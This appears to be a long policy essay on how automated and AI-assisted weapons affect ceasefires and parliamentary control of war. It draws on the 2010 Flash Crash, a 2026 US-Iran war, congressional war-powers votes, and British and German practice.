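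The Institute for the Study of War (2026) judged that in April 2026 Iran's civilian negotiators could not set the country's position on their own, because the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps had taken control of decisions. On April 18, during a ceasefire, the Guards attacked several commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Better communications equipment would not have helped the negotiators, because they lacked authority.

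### Flash wars and the crash of 2010

The "flash war" that White fears, in which two automated forces escalate faster than people can intervene, takes its name from the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. The two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed that afternoon in a joint report:

- **2:32 p.m.** An investment company starts a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims for 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute and ignores the price.
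- **2:41 p.m.** High-speed trading firms that have bought many of the contracts begin selling them too. Volume rises, so the program sells faster.
- **2:45:13 p.m.** Over the next fourteen seconds, the high-speed firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely passing them back and forth. They add only about 200 to their holdings.
- **2:45:28 p.m.** An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange pauses trading in the contract for five seconds. Its price then starts to recover.
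- **3:00 p.m.** Most share prices are back near their earlier levels, after some shares have sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

The selling program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but the volume came partly from firms trying to resell what the program had sold them. The two military systems in UNU's example have much the same flaw, since each reacts to alarm that it helped to cause.

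The comparison is weakest in how the crash ended. The five-second pause applied to every firm at once, so none had to worry that its rivals would carry on trading. Nobody can suspend a war for both sides, and a government that pauses its own weapons may be attacked. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 of the worst trades afterwards, but nobody can undo the deaths caused by a missile strike.

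A powerful ally can sometimes play nearly the same role as the exchange. In June 2025, hours after a ceasefire between Israel and Iran began, Israel sent aircraft to retaliate for missiles that it said Iran had fired. President Trump phoned the Israeli prime minister and publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home. Israel bombed one radar site near Tehran and called off the other strikes. But this worked because Israel depended on American support and the pilots had time to turn back.

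Comparing war to automated trading makes war look faster than it is. A trading program can buy and sell thousands of times a minute at almost no cost, whereas missiles take minutes or hours to arrive and armies run out of them. Cyber operations are more like trading and are the most likely to move too fast for people to control, but so far they have been among the least destructive. *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (Deeks, 2020) describes reports that the US National Security Agency built, or tried to build, a system that would detect attacks and launch counterattacks by itself. Deeks warns that such tools could bring states to the edge of armed conflict without advance notice, but also observes that very few known cyber operations had done enough damage to count as a use of force.

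### What a ceasefire requires of autonomous weapons

Soldiers who miss an official ceasefire order may still notice that the shooting has stopped. An autonomous weapon responds only to the signals its designers provided for, so the designers have to consider how a ceasefire would work before a war starts.

The simplest provision is recall, an authenticated message that orders the weapon to break off. Without authentication, an enemy could stop an attack by forging the message. Recall also needs a working communications link. UNU points out that weapons with AI built into their hardware perform best where communications are disrupted, and that nobody can correct their errors during a mission. The weapons that best resist jamming are therefore likely to be the hardest to recall.

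An expiry time can stop a weapon that has lost contact with its operator. Suppose a ceasefire begins at midnight, but a drone hunting for radars lost contact at 11 p.m. and its software allows it to keep hunting for four more hours. It could still be hunting at 3 a.m., three hours into the ceasefire.

> latest possible attack = time of last contact + expiry period

A drone that loses radio contact before a midnight ceasefire could still be authorized to attack until 3 a.m. Its government could delay the ceasefire by three hours or warn the enemy. The government could also have set a shorter limit on how long the drone may attack without radio contact, but if the limit were thirty minutes, the enemy could stop the drone on any night by jamming its radio for half an hour. Commanders will usually want long limits and diplomats short ones, so a minister should set them.

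Geographic limits do more to control escalation than to end a war. A boundary programmed into a drone can keep it out of a neutral country, but it doesn't stop the drone from attacking inside the boundary when a ceasefire covers that whole area.

Designers must also choose what a weapon does once it has expired or lost contact. It might land, destroy itself or fly home. A large group of drones flying home past enemy radar could look like a new attack. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a system to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or consult an operator. That helps, but the commander's intentions at launch may be out of date an hour later.

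A halt order can't switch everything off, because ships and bases will keep their automatic defences running during a ceasefire in case the enemy breaks it. The danger comes from systems that automatically strike back at the source of an attack. A single stray drone could trigger one by accident and start an exchange of fire.

If an attack happens after the deadline, the government responsible has to persuade the enemy that nobody ordered it. UNU wants such systems to keep auditable "black box" records, but the government supplying them would have an obvious reason to lie, and releasing them might reveal how the weapon works. The government would be more convincing if it warned the enemy before the deadline how many weapons were out of contact and when the last one would expire, because the enemy could then check whether the attacks stopped at that hour.

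### The problem of mines

Naval mines have raised these questions for more than a century, because they attack without anyone deciding on the attack. The Hague Convention of 1907 on contact mines requires unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after the side that laid them loses control of them. It also obliges each side to do its utmost to remove its mines when the war ends.

Even when mines are designed to expire, it is hard to prove that they have. In 1972 the United States mined Haiphong and other North Vietnamese harbours with mines that had built-in time limits, and in the peace agreement of January 1973 it promised to clear them. American crews spent about six months on the operation, including a long interruption over a political dispute, and set off only one mine. Most of the others had presumably expired, but shipping companies needed stronger evidence that the harbours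 were safe.

Iran laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, and NDTV, summarising the New York Times, reported that it had placed them "haphazardly" and that some could drift. Iran had agreed to reopen the strait under the April ceasefire, but according to American officials cited by Crowley (2026), it couldn't find all its mines and lacked the means to remove them. In a briefing carried by CNN's *Pentagon Gives Update on Iran War After Ceasefire Reached* (2026), General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces had destroyed more than 95 percent of Iran's mines, but any left in the strait could still endanger ships.

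Chatham House's *Why demining the Strait of Hormuz will be difficult* (2026) notes that Iran may still have useful information on where its mines are, what types they are and how it set them. But Iran also benefits from uncertainty about whether the strait is clear. Emma Salisbury, a naval scholar quoted by Fortune (2026), said that if the United States declared it clear, Iran would only have to reply that some mines remained. The Guards also laid more mines during the ceasefire, according to Axios' *Iran deploys more mines in the Strait of Hormuz, sources say* (2026). The danger therefore came partly from mines that Iran couldn't control and partly from a decision to lay more.

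### How the fighting in Iran stopped and resumed

Pakistan brokered the first ceasefire of the 2026 war, which Trump announced on the evening of April 7, less than an hour before his deadline for much heavier bombing. *Trump’s Iran ceasefire rocked within hours amid reported missile, drone attacks* (Phillips, 2026) cited defence officials who said that American strikes stopped after the announcement. At least one B-52 bomber returned to England with its weapons still under its wings, according to *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (The War Zone, 2026), apparently after being recalled in flight. The American halt order seems to have worked quickly, but it went to human crews with intact communications.

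Iranian attacks continued the next day. Kuwait reported more than two dozen drones after 8 a.m., and a drone reportedly hit a pumping station on Saudi Arabia's main east-west oil pipeline at about 1 p.m. These drones must have been launched after Trump's announcement. Iran's widely used Shahed drone flies at about 185 kilometres an hour, so in the six hours before 8 a.m. it would have covered about 1,100 kilometres, much more than the distance from western Iran to Kuwait.

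Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blamed poor communications. American forces had destroyed more than 2,000 command and control sites, and he said Iran's forces "can't really talk and coordinate". Iran had warned that word of the ceasefire would take time to reach its units, many of which it had trained to fight without central direction.

Some of the attacks look deliberate, however. ACLED (2026), which collects data on armed conflicts, describes the strikes on Gulf states that morning as a response to the bombing of an Iranian oil refinery. It calls the strikes on Saudi Arabia the largest coordinated attack on oil infrastructure of the war up to then, and says Iran justified its attacks mainly by citing Israel's continuing operations in Lebanon. Units that hadn't heard about the ceasefire would be unlikely to coordinate so well. Probably some attacks were deliberate and others came from units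 that hadn't heard, but Kuwait could hardly have told which were which as it was being attacked.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S., Israel and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire but attacks resume* (2026) reported that it was also unclear when the deal started or what it included. Pakistan said it covered Lebanon, while Israel and the United States said it did not. Israel hit more than 100 Hezbollah sites there in ten minutes that day. An officer programming a drone's geographic limits to comply with the ceasefire would have had to decide whether it covered Lebanon, which the governments had not settled.

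The ceasefire mostly held for several weeks, until Iran launched missiles and drones on May 4, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth and Caine give update on Iran after ceasefire violations* (2026). When fighting flared up again in June, Trump called for an immediate stop, and Iran's joint military command soon announced a halt to offensive strikes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On June 17, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum formalising the ceasefire and allowing sixty days for talks.

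ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) describes a pattern in the clashes up to July. Iran would attack a commercial ship, the United States would carry out limited strikes, and Iran would fire at Gulf states allied with Washington. For a while, both governments kept the violence at a level they could tolerate. On July 8, Trump declared the ceasefire "over", and American forces struck for a second consecutive night. They hit 90 targets over a wider area, including, according to Iran, two bridges.

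None of these accounts attributes a violation to an autonomous weapon that missed an order to stop. The July escalation followed a president's public decision. Iran's leaders may also have chosen to retaliate faster. *‘No geographical limits’* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, describes a shift over thirty months from measured, delayed retaliation to an immediate and unannounced response. This may be partly a bluff, but if Iran means it, its leaders have given up days in which either side could have reconsidered.

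The sixty days ran out on August 17 without a permanent deal. In late November the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start of the war, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

### Planning the end

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later became a senior Pentagon official, argued in *Every War Must End* (1971) that governments plan the opening of a war far better than its end. Japan prepared the attack on Pearl Harbor in great detail but had only a vague idea of how the United States would come to accept terms. Among the reasons he gave is that staffs can calculate what their own forces will do in the first weeks, whereas the end usually depends on the enemy's decisions. Another is that officials who propose concessions risk being accused of treason, so a government may keep fighting after most of its members have stopped expecting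 to win.

The 2026 war fits this argument well. Caine listed three objectives: to destroy Iran's missiles and drones, its navy and its defence industry. Staffs can turn all three into target lists, which targeting software helps them work through faster. None includes terms that Iran's leaders might accept or a plan for reopening the strait. Caine said American forces had met the objectives in 38 days, yet nearly eight months later CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* was still reporting an American blockade and Iranian claims of burning tankers.

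Speed can also benefit both sides by shortening a war. In 1991, the American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in a 100-hour ground campaign, and a slower one would probably have killed more people. The coalition had a limited aim that it could achieve by force, without Iraq's consent. But the American generals who met the Iraqis to arrange the ceasefire had few political instructions. They let Iraq keep flying helicopters, which Saddam Hussein then used against rebels. Slower wars are not necessarily easier to end. In Korea, negotiators talked for two years while the fighting continued, largely because they disagreed about prisoners.

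Faster operations seem most likely to make a war harder to end when they destroy the enemy's ability to order its forces to stop. The opening strikes on Iran killed its supreme leader, and later ones wrecked the network that would have carried a halt order. The economist Thomas Schelling warned in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that even in a nuclear war, a government may need an enemy leadership that can still surrender and call off its forces. But attacking that leadership early may save lives by disrupting the enemy's defence. Political leaders therefore have to decide before the first strike which enemy commanders and communications to leave alone. Software that can find all of them within hours gives political leaders less time to change their minds.

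## The United States Congress and wars that move faster than its votes

President Trump decided when the American war in Iran began and, in July 2026, when the ceasefire was over. Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war, voted 21 times between March and November on whether to end American involvement, and the war continued. War may have become too fast for a legislature of 535 members, or legal rulings and party loyalty may have weakened Congress long before any general used AI. If Congress was already weak, slower weapons would do little to restore its power.

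### Sudden attacks and the Constitution

The men who wrote the Constitution in 1787 already worried that Congress would vote too slowly on war. Their first draft gave Congress the power to "make" war. *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026) recounts that Charles Pinckney of South Carolina thought the House of Representatives would make quick deliberation impractical and wanted to give the power to the Senate alone. James Madison persuaded the convention to replace "make" with "declare" so that the president could repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote.

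A president who shoots down incoming missiles needs no permission from Congress. The dispute over war powers is mostly about wars the United States starts. In 1801, after the ruler of Tripoli declared war, Thomas Jefferson sent warships but told Congress that he could not go "beyond the line of defense" without its approval. Later presidents have claimed far more power, especially since Harry Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without asking Congress.

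### The War Powers Resolution

Congress tried to recover its role after Vietnam with the War Powers Resolution, a statute that it passed over President Nixon's veto in November 1973. It has four main requirements:

- The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending armed forces into hostilities.
- If Congress has not declared war, the president must report to it within 48 hours of sending them.
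- Sixty days after that report is due, the president must stop using the forces unless Congress has authorized the operation or extended the deadline. The president can take 30 more days if a safe withdrawal requires it.
- Congress can order the forces out at any time by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass by simple majority and the president cannot veto.

In 1983, the Supreme Court undermined Congress's power under the War Powers Resolution to force a withdrawal by concurrent resolution. In *INS v. Chadha*, the House of Representatives had acted alone to overturn a decision letting a man stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change legal rights and duties only by passing a bill and presenting it to the president. No court has applied that ruling to the War Powers Resolution, but the conventional view, according to *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War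 in Iran* (Anderson, 2026), is that a concurrent resolution can no longer force a president to withdraw.

Congress responded by creating a fast track in the Senate for joint resolutions, which have the force of law but go to the president for signature. To end a war against the president's wishes, Congress now needs enough votes to override a veto. With every member voting, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives instead of 51 and 218. Congress has passed two joint resolutions this way, on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, and Trump vetoed both.

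### What presidents' lawyers count as a war

The executive branch has its own test for when the Constitution requires a vote. Its lawyers say the president may order an attack that serves important national interests, as long as the "nature, scope, and duration" of the operation do not make it a war. As Anderson explains, they reserve that word for prolonged and substantial fighting that typically exposes American personnel to significant risk. They base this claim largely on history, arguing that presidents have often used force without approval and that Congress has mostly accepted it.

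In 2011 the Obama administration adopted a similarly narrow interpretation of "hostilities", which start the 60-day clock. American forces began bombing Libya on March 19 and were still taking part in NATO's campaign when the 60 days ran out in May. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told a Senate committee in June that the operation didn't amount to hostilities under the 1973 law. He argued that the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited.

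The Trump administration went further in autumn 2025, during its strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs. As the 60-day limit approached, it argued that these strikes were not hostilities either, because drones carried out most of them and the boats' crews could not endanger any American. If that argument is right, a president can avoid the time limit by using weapons that keep Americans out of range.

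### Campaigns with no American in danger

The law professor Eric Talbot Jensen predicted that presidents would argue this way in *Future War and the War Powers Resolution* (2014). Jensen points out that the statute applies when "United States Armed Forces are introduced" into hostilities, and that Congress wrote those words with people on a battlefield in mind. Jensen expected presidents to decide that drones, cyber tools and autonomous weapons did not trigger the law, and to send Congress no report.

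A president could say that a drone is equipment and that its pilot, sitting in Nevada, has not been introduced into hostilities. This reading is strained, because the pilot belongs to the armed forces and is using force, and a country under attack by a hundred American drones would have little doubt that American forces were involved. The argument is a little stronger for an autonomous weapon, because there may be no American taking part when it attacks. The law's remedy, which is for the president to remove the forces, also suits such weapons poorly, because a campaign run from Nevada may have no troops abroad to withdraw.

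Courts have generally avoided these disputes, so in practice the president's lawyers decide whether the 60-day clock has started. Under the interpretation they used for Libya and the boats, a drone campaign could continue for years without starting the clock. Another part of the statute requires a report when forces equipped for combat enter a foreign country's territory or airspace, but that report does not start the clock.

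Jensen proposes extending the law to the "supplies or capabilities" of the armed forces as well as their personnel, which would plainly cover a drone or attack software. He would also extend it beyond hostilities to violations of another country's sovereignty. The first change seems easy to defend, but the second might cover much routine spying on foreign networks, and Congress could receive so many reports that it overlooked the important ones.

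### An exchange that lasts an hour

Suppose that automated American and enemy vessels fight for an hour at sea and then stop. The president has probably consulted nobody, and the first report to Congress is due 47 hours after the shooting ends. If Congress then uses the timetable that the 1973 law sets for a concurrent resolution, the two chambers have this long between them:

> 2 × (15 days in committee + 3 days to hold a vote) = 36 days

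Congress can act before an exchange of fire sped up by AI begins, but no legislature could vote on one while it was happening. Afterward, Congress could at most forbid another.

The Senate's fast track is for resolutions to withdraw forces from hostilities, so it is harder to use once the fighting has stopped. On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that was over within hours. Eleven days later, Republican senators objected that a resolution on Venezuela did not qualify for the fast track because no hostilities were under way. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026) records a 50–50 tie, which the vice president broke in the Republicans' favour. In April the Senate upheld a similar objection, by 51 votes to 47, to a resolution meant to head off a war with Cuba, so senators could also lose the fast track by acting before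 hostilities began.

A president can also treat each short clash as a separate event, so a year of hour-long exchanges might never reach the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. The Reagan administration treated clashes this way in 1987 and 1988, when American ships repeatedly fought Iranian forces in the Persian Gulf.

Cyber operations give Congress the least opportunity to intervene. Deeks describes an American defensive tool, Tutelage, that inspects three million packets of data a second on a Pentagon network. Defences have to work at about that speed to keep up with attacks. Deeks is also concerned that small operations are hard for outsiders to detect and don't need the broad legislative support that a large war does, so members of Congress may learn the facts only afterwards. Autonomy may also shift influence within the government towards the defence ministry, since diplomats and government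 lawyers cannot advise on a response that has already happened. Deeks presented this in 2020 as a danger to prepare for, and the secrecy of cyber operations makes it hard to know how much of it has happened.

### Twenty-one votes on Iran

In June 2025, American forces bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in a single night. Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator from Virginia, had already introduced a resolution to require Congress's approval. The Senate rejected it on June 27 by 53 votes to 47, after a ceasefire had taken hold.

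The 2026 war lasted long enough for Congress to vote on it many times. The Senate figures in this table come from the Senate's own roll calls. The House figures come from the House Republican Cloakroom's *Vote Series I* (2026), Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 559* (2026), Bloomberg Government's *US House Lawmakers Reject Iran War Powers Effort in Tied Vote* (2026) and, for March, Legis1 (2026).

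| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Measure | For–against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Senate | S.J.Res. 104 | 47–53 | Failed |
| March 5 | House | H.Con.Res. 38 | 212–219 | Failed |
| March 18 | Senate | S.J.Res. 118 | 47–53 | Failed |
| March 24 | Senate | S.J.Res. 116 | 47–53 | Failed |
| April 15 | Senate | S.J.Res. 123 | 47–52 | Failed |
| April 16 | House | H.Con.Res. 40 | 213–214 | Failed |
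| April 22 | Senate | S.J.Res. 114 | 46–51 | Failed |
| April 30 | Senate | S.J.Res. 184 | 47–50 | Failed |
| May 13 | Senate | S.J.Res. 163 | 49–50 | Failed |
| May 14 | House | H.Con.Res. 75 | 212–212 | Failed |
| May 19 | Senate | S.J.Res. 185 | 50–47 | Left committee |
| June 3 | House | H.Con.Res. 86 | 215–208 | Passed |
| June 16 | Senate | S.J.Res. 172 | 47–48 | Failed |
| June 23 | Senate | H.Con.Res. 86 | 50–48 | Passed |
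| June 24 | Senate | S.J.Res. 185 | 47–50 | Failed |
| July 23 | House | H.Con.Res. 89 | 214–208 | Passed |
| July 23 | Senate | S.J.Res. 180 | 47–49 | Failed |
| July 30 | Senate | S.J.Res. 181 | 49–50 | Failed |
| September | House | H.Con.Res. 93 | | Passed |
| September 24 | Senate | H.Con.Res. 89 | 49–50 | Failed |
| November 19 | Senate | H.Con.Res. 93 | 48–51 | Failed |

The votes on Senate joint resolutions were procedural: senators were deciding whether to take a measure out of committee or begin debating it.

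Trump reported the war to Congress on March 2, so the 60 days ran out on May 1. According to CBS News' *Senate defeats 7th attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*, the administration argued that the April 7 ceasefire had stopped the clock. Trump wrote to congressional leaders on May 1 that hostilities had "terminated". The statute does not provide for stopping the clock, and American ships were still blockading the Strait of Hormuz two weeks after the letter. The argument became harder to defend after large-scale strikes resumed in July. Even if those strikes counted as a new war, its 60 days would have run out in early September, and the fighting continued well past then.

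Congress came closest to stopping the war on June 23, when the Senate adopted a concurrent resolution that the House had already passed. It was the first such measure on Iran to pass both chambers during the war. But two Republicans were absent, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026). Jewish Insider's *Senate approves House-passed Iran war powers resolution in largely symbolic move* (2026) explains that Democrats could exploit the absences because the concurrent resolution needed no further procedural votes. The next day, the Senate refused to take up S.J.Res. 185, which would have had the force of law if it had passed both chambers and survived a veto. Gregory Meeks, the House Democrat who sponsored the concurrent resolution, insisted that it bound the president anyway, but Trump did not treat it as binding.

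Anderson argues that the June resolution could still matter in court. Presidents defend their power to use force partly by pointing to Congress's silence, and two majorities opposed to the war make that claim harder to believe. Some judges have suggested that they might hear a war powers case if Congress and the president reached an open impasse. Hurowitz (2026) reports in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* that NIAC Action, an Iranian American advocacy group, sued in September to have the war declared unconstitutional.

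### Was Congress too slow?

Congress's opposition to the war barely grew as the months passed, which suggests that lack of time was not its main problem. Forty-seven senators opposed the war in the first Senate vote, four days after it began, and 48 did in the last, nearly nine months later. The number stayed between 46 and 50 throughout, and the close results depended heavily on who was absent.

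Congress also had some time before the war. Under the Senate's fast-track rules, a joint resolution must normally wait ten days before senators can force it out of committee. The Senate voted on S.J.Res. 104 on the fifth day of the war, so its sponsors had probably introduced it before the first strike. Some members had anticipated the war, but the Senate did not vote on it before it began.

Party loyalty explains much of this. Trump's party controlled both chambers, and no more than a few Republicans opposed him in any of the votes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War* (2026) names four House Democrats who voted with most Republicans on March 5. The result would have been reversed if those four had switched sides. In November the Republicans lost their majorities in both chambers, partly because of the war, according to a New York Times report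 cited in Xinhua's *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war* (2026). Two weeks later, all but three of the Republican senators who voted still backed the president.

Supporters of the war avoided responsibility in another way. Senator Chris Van Hollen complained in June, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2026), that colleagues who cheered on the war had never proposed a resolution to authorize it. A member who votes for neither an authorization nor a withdrawal can wait to see how the war turns out. Kaine found it odd that the law would require Trump to submit a nuclear agreement with Iran to Congress and ask it for more money, while Trump claimed he could resume the bombing without asking.

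Speed better explains why Congress did not vote on the strikes of June 2025 or the raid in Venezuela, since both ended before it could. But this problem is also older than military AI. In 1986, American aircraft finished bombing Libya within minutes. In each case the president chose the date and could have asked Congress beforehand. Presidents have reasons not to ask, such as keeping an attack secret, but faster weapons did not force them to act without a vote.

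AI may weaken Congress more by making wars easier to ignore than by making them faster. Anderson attributes the shift in votes by early June to the war's growing unpopularity, the missed 60-day deadline and primary defeats of sitting Republicans. By then Americans were paying more for fuel, and Kaine said 13 American troops had been killed. A campaign fought with drones and software that killed no Americans and did not raise fuel prices would put much less pressure on members to vote against their president.

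### Changing the default

In 2021 Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders proposed cutting the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit to 20 days and ending funding automatically if Congress had not authorized the operation by then. A president can currently keep fighting if Congress does nothing, but under the bill would need to win a vote. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided commit a crime, so Pentagon lawyers would have a personal reason to take the deadline seriously. The bill also defined hostilities to include force used remotely or intermittently, so the law would cover drone campaigns and repeated short clashes. The bill never became law, and a future version would probably need either a president willing to sign away power or enough votes to override a veto.

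Congress can withhold new money without any such law. The Pentagon asked for about $80 billion in June, mostly because of the war, and either chamber could refuse by simple majority, which the president cannot veto. But members rarely want to hold up the rest of the government to stop a war. On August 8, a month after Trump declared the ceasefire over, the Senate voted 90 to 6 for a bill to continue government funding into the next fiscal year. Narrower limits have sometimes worked better. After Trump vetoed the Yemen resolution, Congress restricted some American activities there through annual defence legislation, and he accepted the restrictions to get the rest of the bill.

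None of these measures would affect the first hour of an automated exchange. Congress could influence that hour only by deciding beforehand what the president may do. In 1955 it authorized President Eisenhower to defend Taiwan if he judged it necessary, and the authorization stayed in force for almost twenty years. A modern version could permit American ships to defend themselves automatically but require another vote before any strike on enemy territory. It would need an expiry date, because presidents have used the authorization passed after the September 11, 2001 attacks against groups that did not exist when it passed.

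Congress also needs to know which systems could start a fight. It already requires the Pentagon to report some cyber operations within 48 hours, and in 2026 it was considering rules on autonomous weapons in the annual defence bill. Deeks recommends that legislatures acquire more technical expertise and pass laws limiting how governments develop and use autonomous cyber tools. Ideally, Congress should receive a report on any weapon that can return fire by itself before the military deploys it. The report should state where the weapon will operate, what it may attack without human approval and who can stop it.

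Much of this would have to be secret, so a member who objected could not easily tell voters why. Better information also helps only if Congress is willing to act on it. In 2026, members knew that the country was at war with Iran, roughly what the war was costing, and when the legal deadline had passed.

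## The British and German parliaments

Congress has a legal power over war that it struggles to use. The British Parliament has no such power, and the German Bundestag has a stronger one. If fast fighting makes legislatures irrelevant whatever the law says, the British and German parliaments should have about equally little influence over war decisions.

### How the House of Commons gained a say

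British ministers can go to war without a statute under the royal prerogative, a set of old Crown powers. RUSI's *‘Unconventional Practices’* explains that Parliament's formal role is limited to funding the armed forces and passing the laws that keep them in existence. Ministers have no legal duty even to keep members of parliament (MPs) informed, according to a House of Commons Library briefing quoted in The Week's *Houthi air strikes*.

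Tony Blair changed the custom in March 2003 by asking the Commons to approve the invasion of Iraq before it began. MPs approved it by 412 votes to 149, the first prior approval of its kind in modern times according to *Mind the Gap*. In March 2011, David Cameron's government acknowledged that a convention had developed that the Commons should have a chance to debate military action before it starts, except in an emergency. Politicians follow such a convention, although no court enforces it. BFPG's *Government Foreign Policy Must Reckon with an Increasingly Muscular Parliament* calls that month's vote on Libya the first real use of the convention, but British forces had begun attacking two days before MPs voted.

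The convention had its greatest effect on August 29, 2013, when the Commons voted 285 to 272 to reject military action against Syria over a chemical attack near Damascus. According to the Hansard Society's *Does Parliament decide on war*, Cameron was the first prime minister since 1782 to lose a vote on military action. He dropped the plan, although no law obliged him to. MPs later approved air strikes on the Islamic State group in Iraq in 2014 and in Syria in 2015.

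### Urgent and secret action

In April 2018, Theresa May joined the United States and France in bombing Syrian chemical weapons sites without a parliamentary vote. The Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action* notes that she made a statement to MPs afterwards but did not ask them to approve the strikes. Her government justified the strikes on humanitarian grounds, and May told MPs that the operation had required speed and secrecy.

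The dates weaken the argument from speed. In 2013, Cameron recalled MPs from their summer break, and the Commons voted eight days after the chemical attack. In 2018, MPs were again on a break, and the strikes came seven days after a chemical attack. May had nearly as much time to hold a vote as Cameron, but she had also seen him lose his. Secrecy was a better reason not to hold one, though President Trump had spent days threatening on social media to attack. The British part of the operation took one night, so it was over before MPs returned.

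According to UK Parliament, a Commons committee that examined Parliament's role in 2019 wanted the government to keep the power to deploy forces, since a government already depends on the confidence of the Commons, but found a clear expectation that ministers would seek approval first wherever possible. Army Technology quotes the committee as advising that, in exceptional cases, ministers should make a statement at the earliest feasible moment and, where necessary, seek approval afterwards. The government answered that it needed to make "rapid, discreet decisions" and that the existing balance was correct. The committee's proposal to write the convention into a Commons resolution was not adopted.

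Rishi Sunak relied on the same exception in January 2024, when British and American forces struck the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships in the Red Sea. He told MPs that the strikes complied with the convention and that ministers must keep the power to act in emergencies (parliamentary record, Parallel Parliament, 2024). Yet Britain and its allies had publicly warned the Houthis more than a week earlier, and the Commons was sitting on the day he gave the order. If the exception covers a strike threatened a week in advance, it could cover almost any air strike. The Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights' *UK war powers convention now devoid of content* concludes that the convention no longer has any substance, which is slightly too strong, because Sunak still felt he had to argue that he had followed it.

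A House of Lords committee recommended in *Proceed with Caution* (2023), its report on AI in weapon systems, that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout a weapon's life, and give Parliament enough time and information to examine policy before problems arose. The government replied in February 2024 that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, but it declined to adopt a definition. Without one, ministers can decide case by case what "fully autonomous" means, which makes the promise hard for MPs to check.

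### British bases and the war on Iran

When the war on Iran began in February 2026, Prime Minister Keir Starmer decided that Britain would not join the American and Israeli attack, though British jets flew defensive patrols from the first day. The next evening he let American forces use British bases to destroy Iranian missiles in their depots and launchers. He explained both decisions to the Commons on March 2, according to Parallel Parliament's *Middle East Debate* (2026). The House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reports that on March 20 the government extended the permission to cover strikes on missile sites threatening ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

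Ministers did not ask for Parliament's approval at either point. On March 23, the independent MP Ayoub Khan asked the defence secretary, John Healey, to allow a vote on the bases. Healey replied that MPs had plenty of opportunities to debate, including almost an hour and a half that day (Parallel Parliament, 2026). James MacCleary, the Liberal Democrat spokesman, asked whether the meaning of "defensive" had changed since the House last sat. Healey said the principles hadn't changed, and he told another MP that the permission did not cover Iranian power plants (fuller record, Parallel Parliament). MPs therefore got one limit stated in public, but when one asked whether Britain could refuse individual American targets, a junior minister declined to give details, citing operational security (Parallel Parliament, *Iran*, 2026).

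In 2020, Starmer himself had proposed a law requiring the Commons to consent to military action. On March 16, the Green MP Ellie Chowns reminded Healey of this and asked him to support her own bill, but he said only that he would look at it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). Her bill would require the Commons to approve deployments in advance, as well as the use of British bases by foreign forces, according to UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict (Requirements) Bill*. A rival bill from Jeremy Corbyn, the former Labour leader, included exemptions and allowed retrospective approval in some circumstances, according to UK Parliament's *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill*. Bills that MPs introduce without government backing seldom become law.

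The speed of the war did not take the decision away from Starmer, who had enough time to keep Britain out of the attack and to set conditions on the use of its bases. Speed doesn't explain the lack of a parliamentary vote either. The permission to use the bases was still in force in July, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, decided to keep it, according to i24NEWS's *Burnham approves use of UK bases for some US strikes on Iran* (2026). Parliament could have debated and voted on it many times by then.

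### Germany's parliamentary army

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, does not mention sending troops abroad, but the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in July 1994 that the Bundestag must approve every deployment of armed forces abroad, in principle before it begins. The court has since called the German military a "parliamentary army". Bundestag Research Services' *The Bundestag’s role in the foreign, development, and defence policies of Germany* (2026) explains that members vote on each deployment separately and vote again to extend it. They can't pass a general law that lets the government send forces wherever it chooses, so an open-ended authorization like the one Congress gave Eisenhower for Taiwan would probably be unlawful in Germany.

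Under the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005, the government's request for a deployment must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and it can withdraw its consent later. For minor deployments, consent is automatic after seven days unless a parliamentary group or 5 percent of the members demand a debate.

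The German parliament must approve a deployment when there is a specific expectation that German soldiers will become involved in armed hostilities, even if nobody has fired yet. The court applies this test to small operations too, because they can grow into wars. The 15 or so soldiers Germany sent to Greenland in January 2026 did not need a vote, since they went only for consultations.

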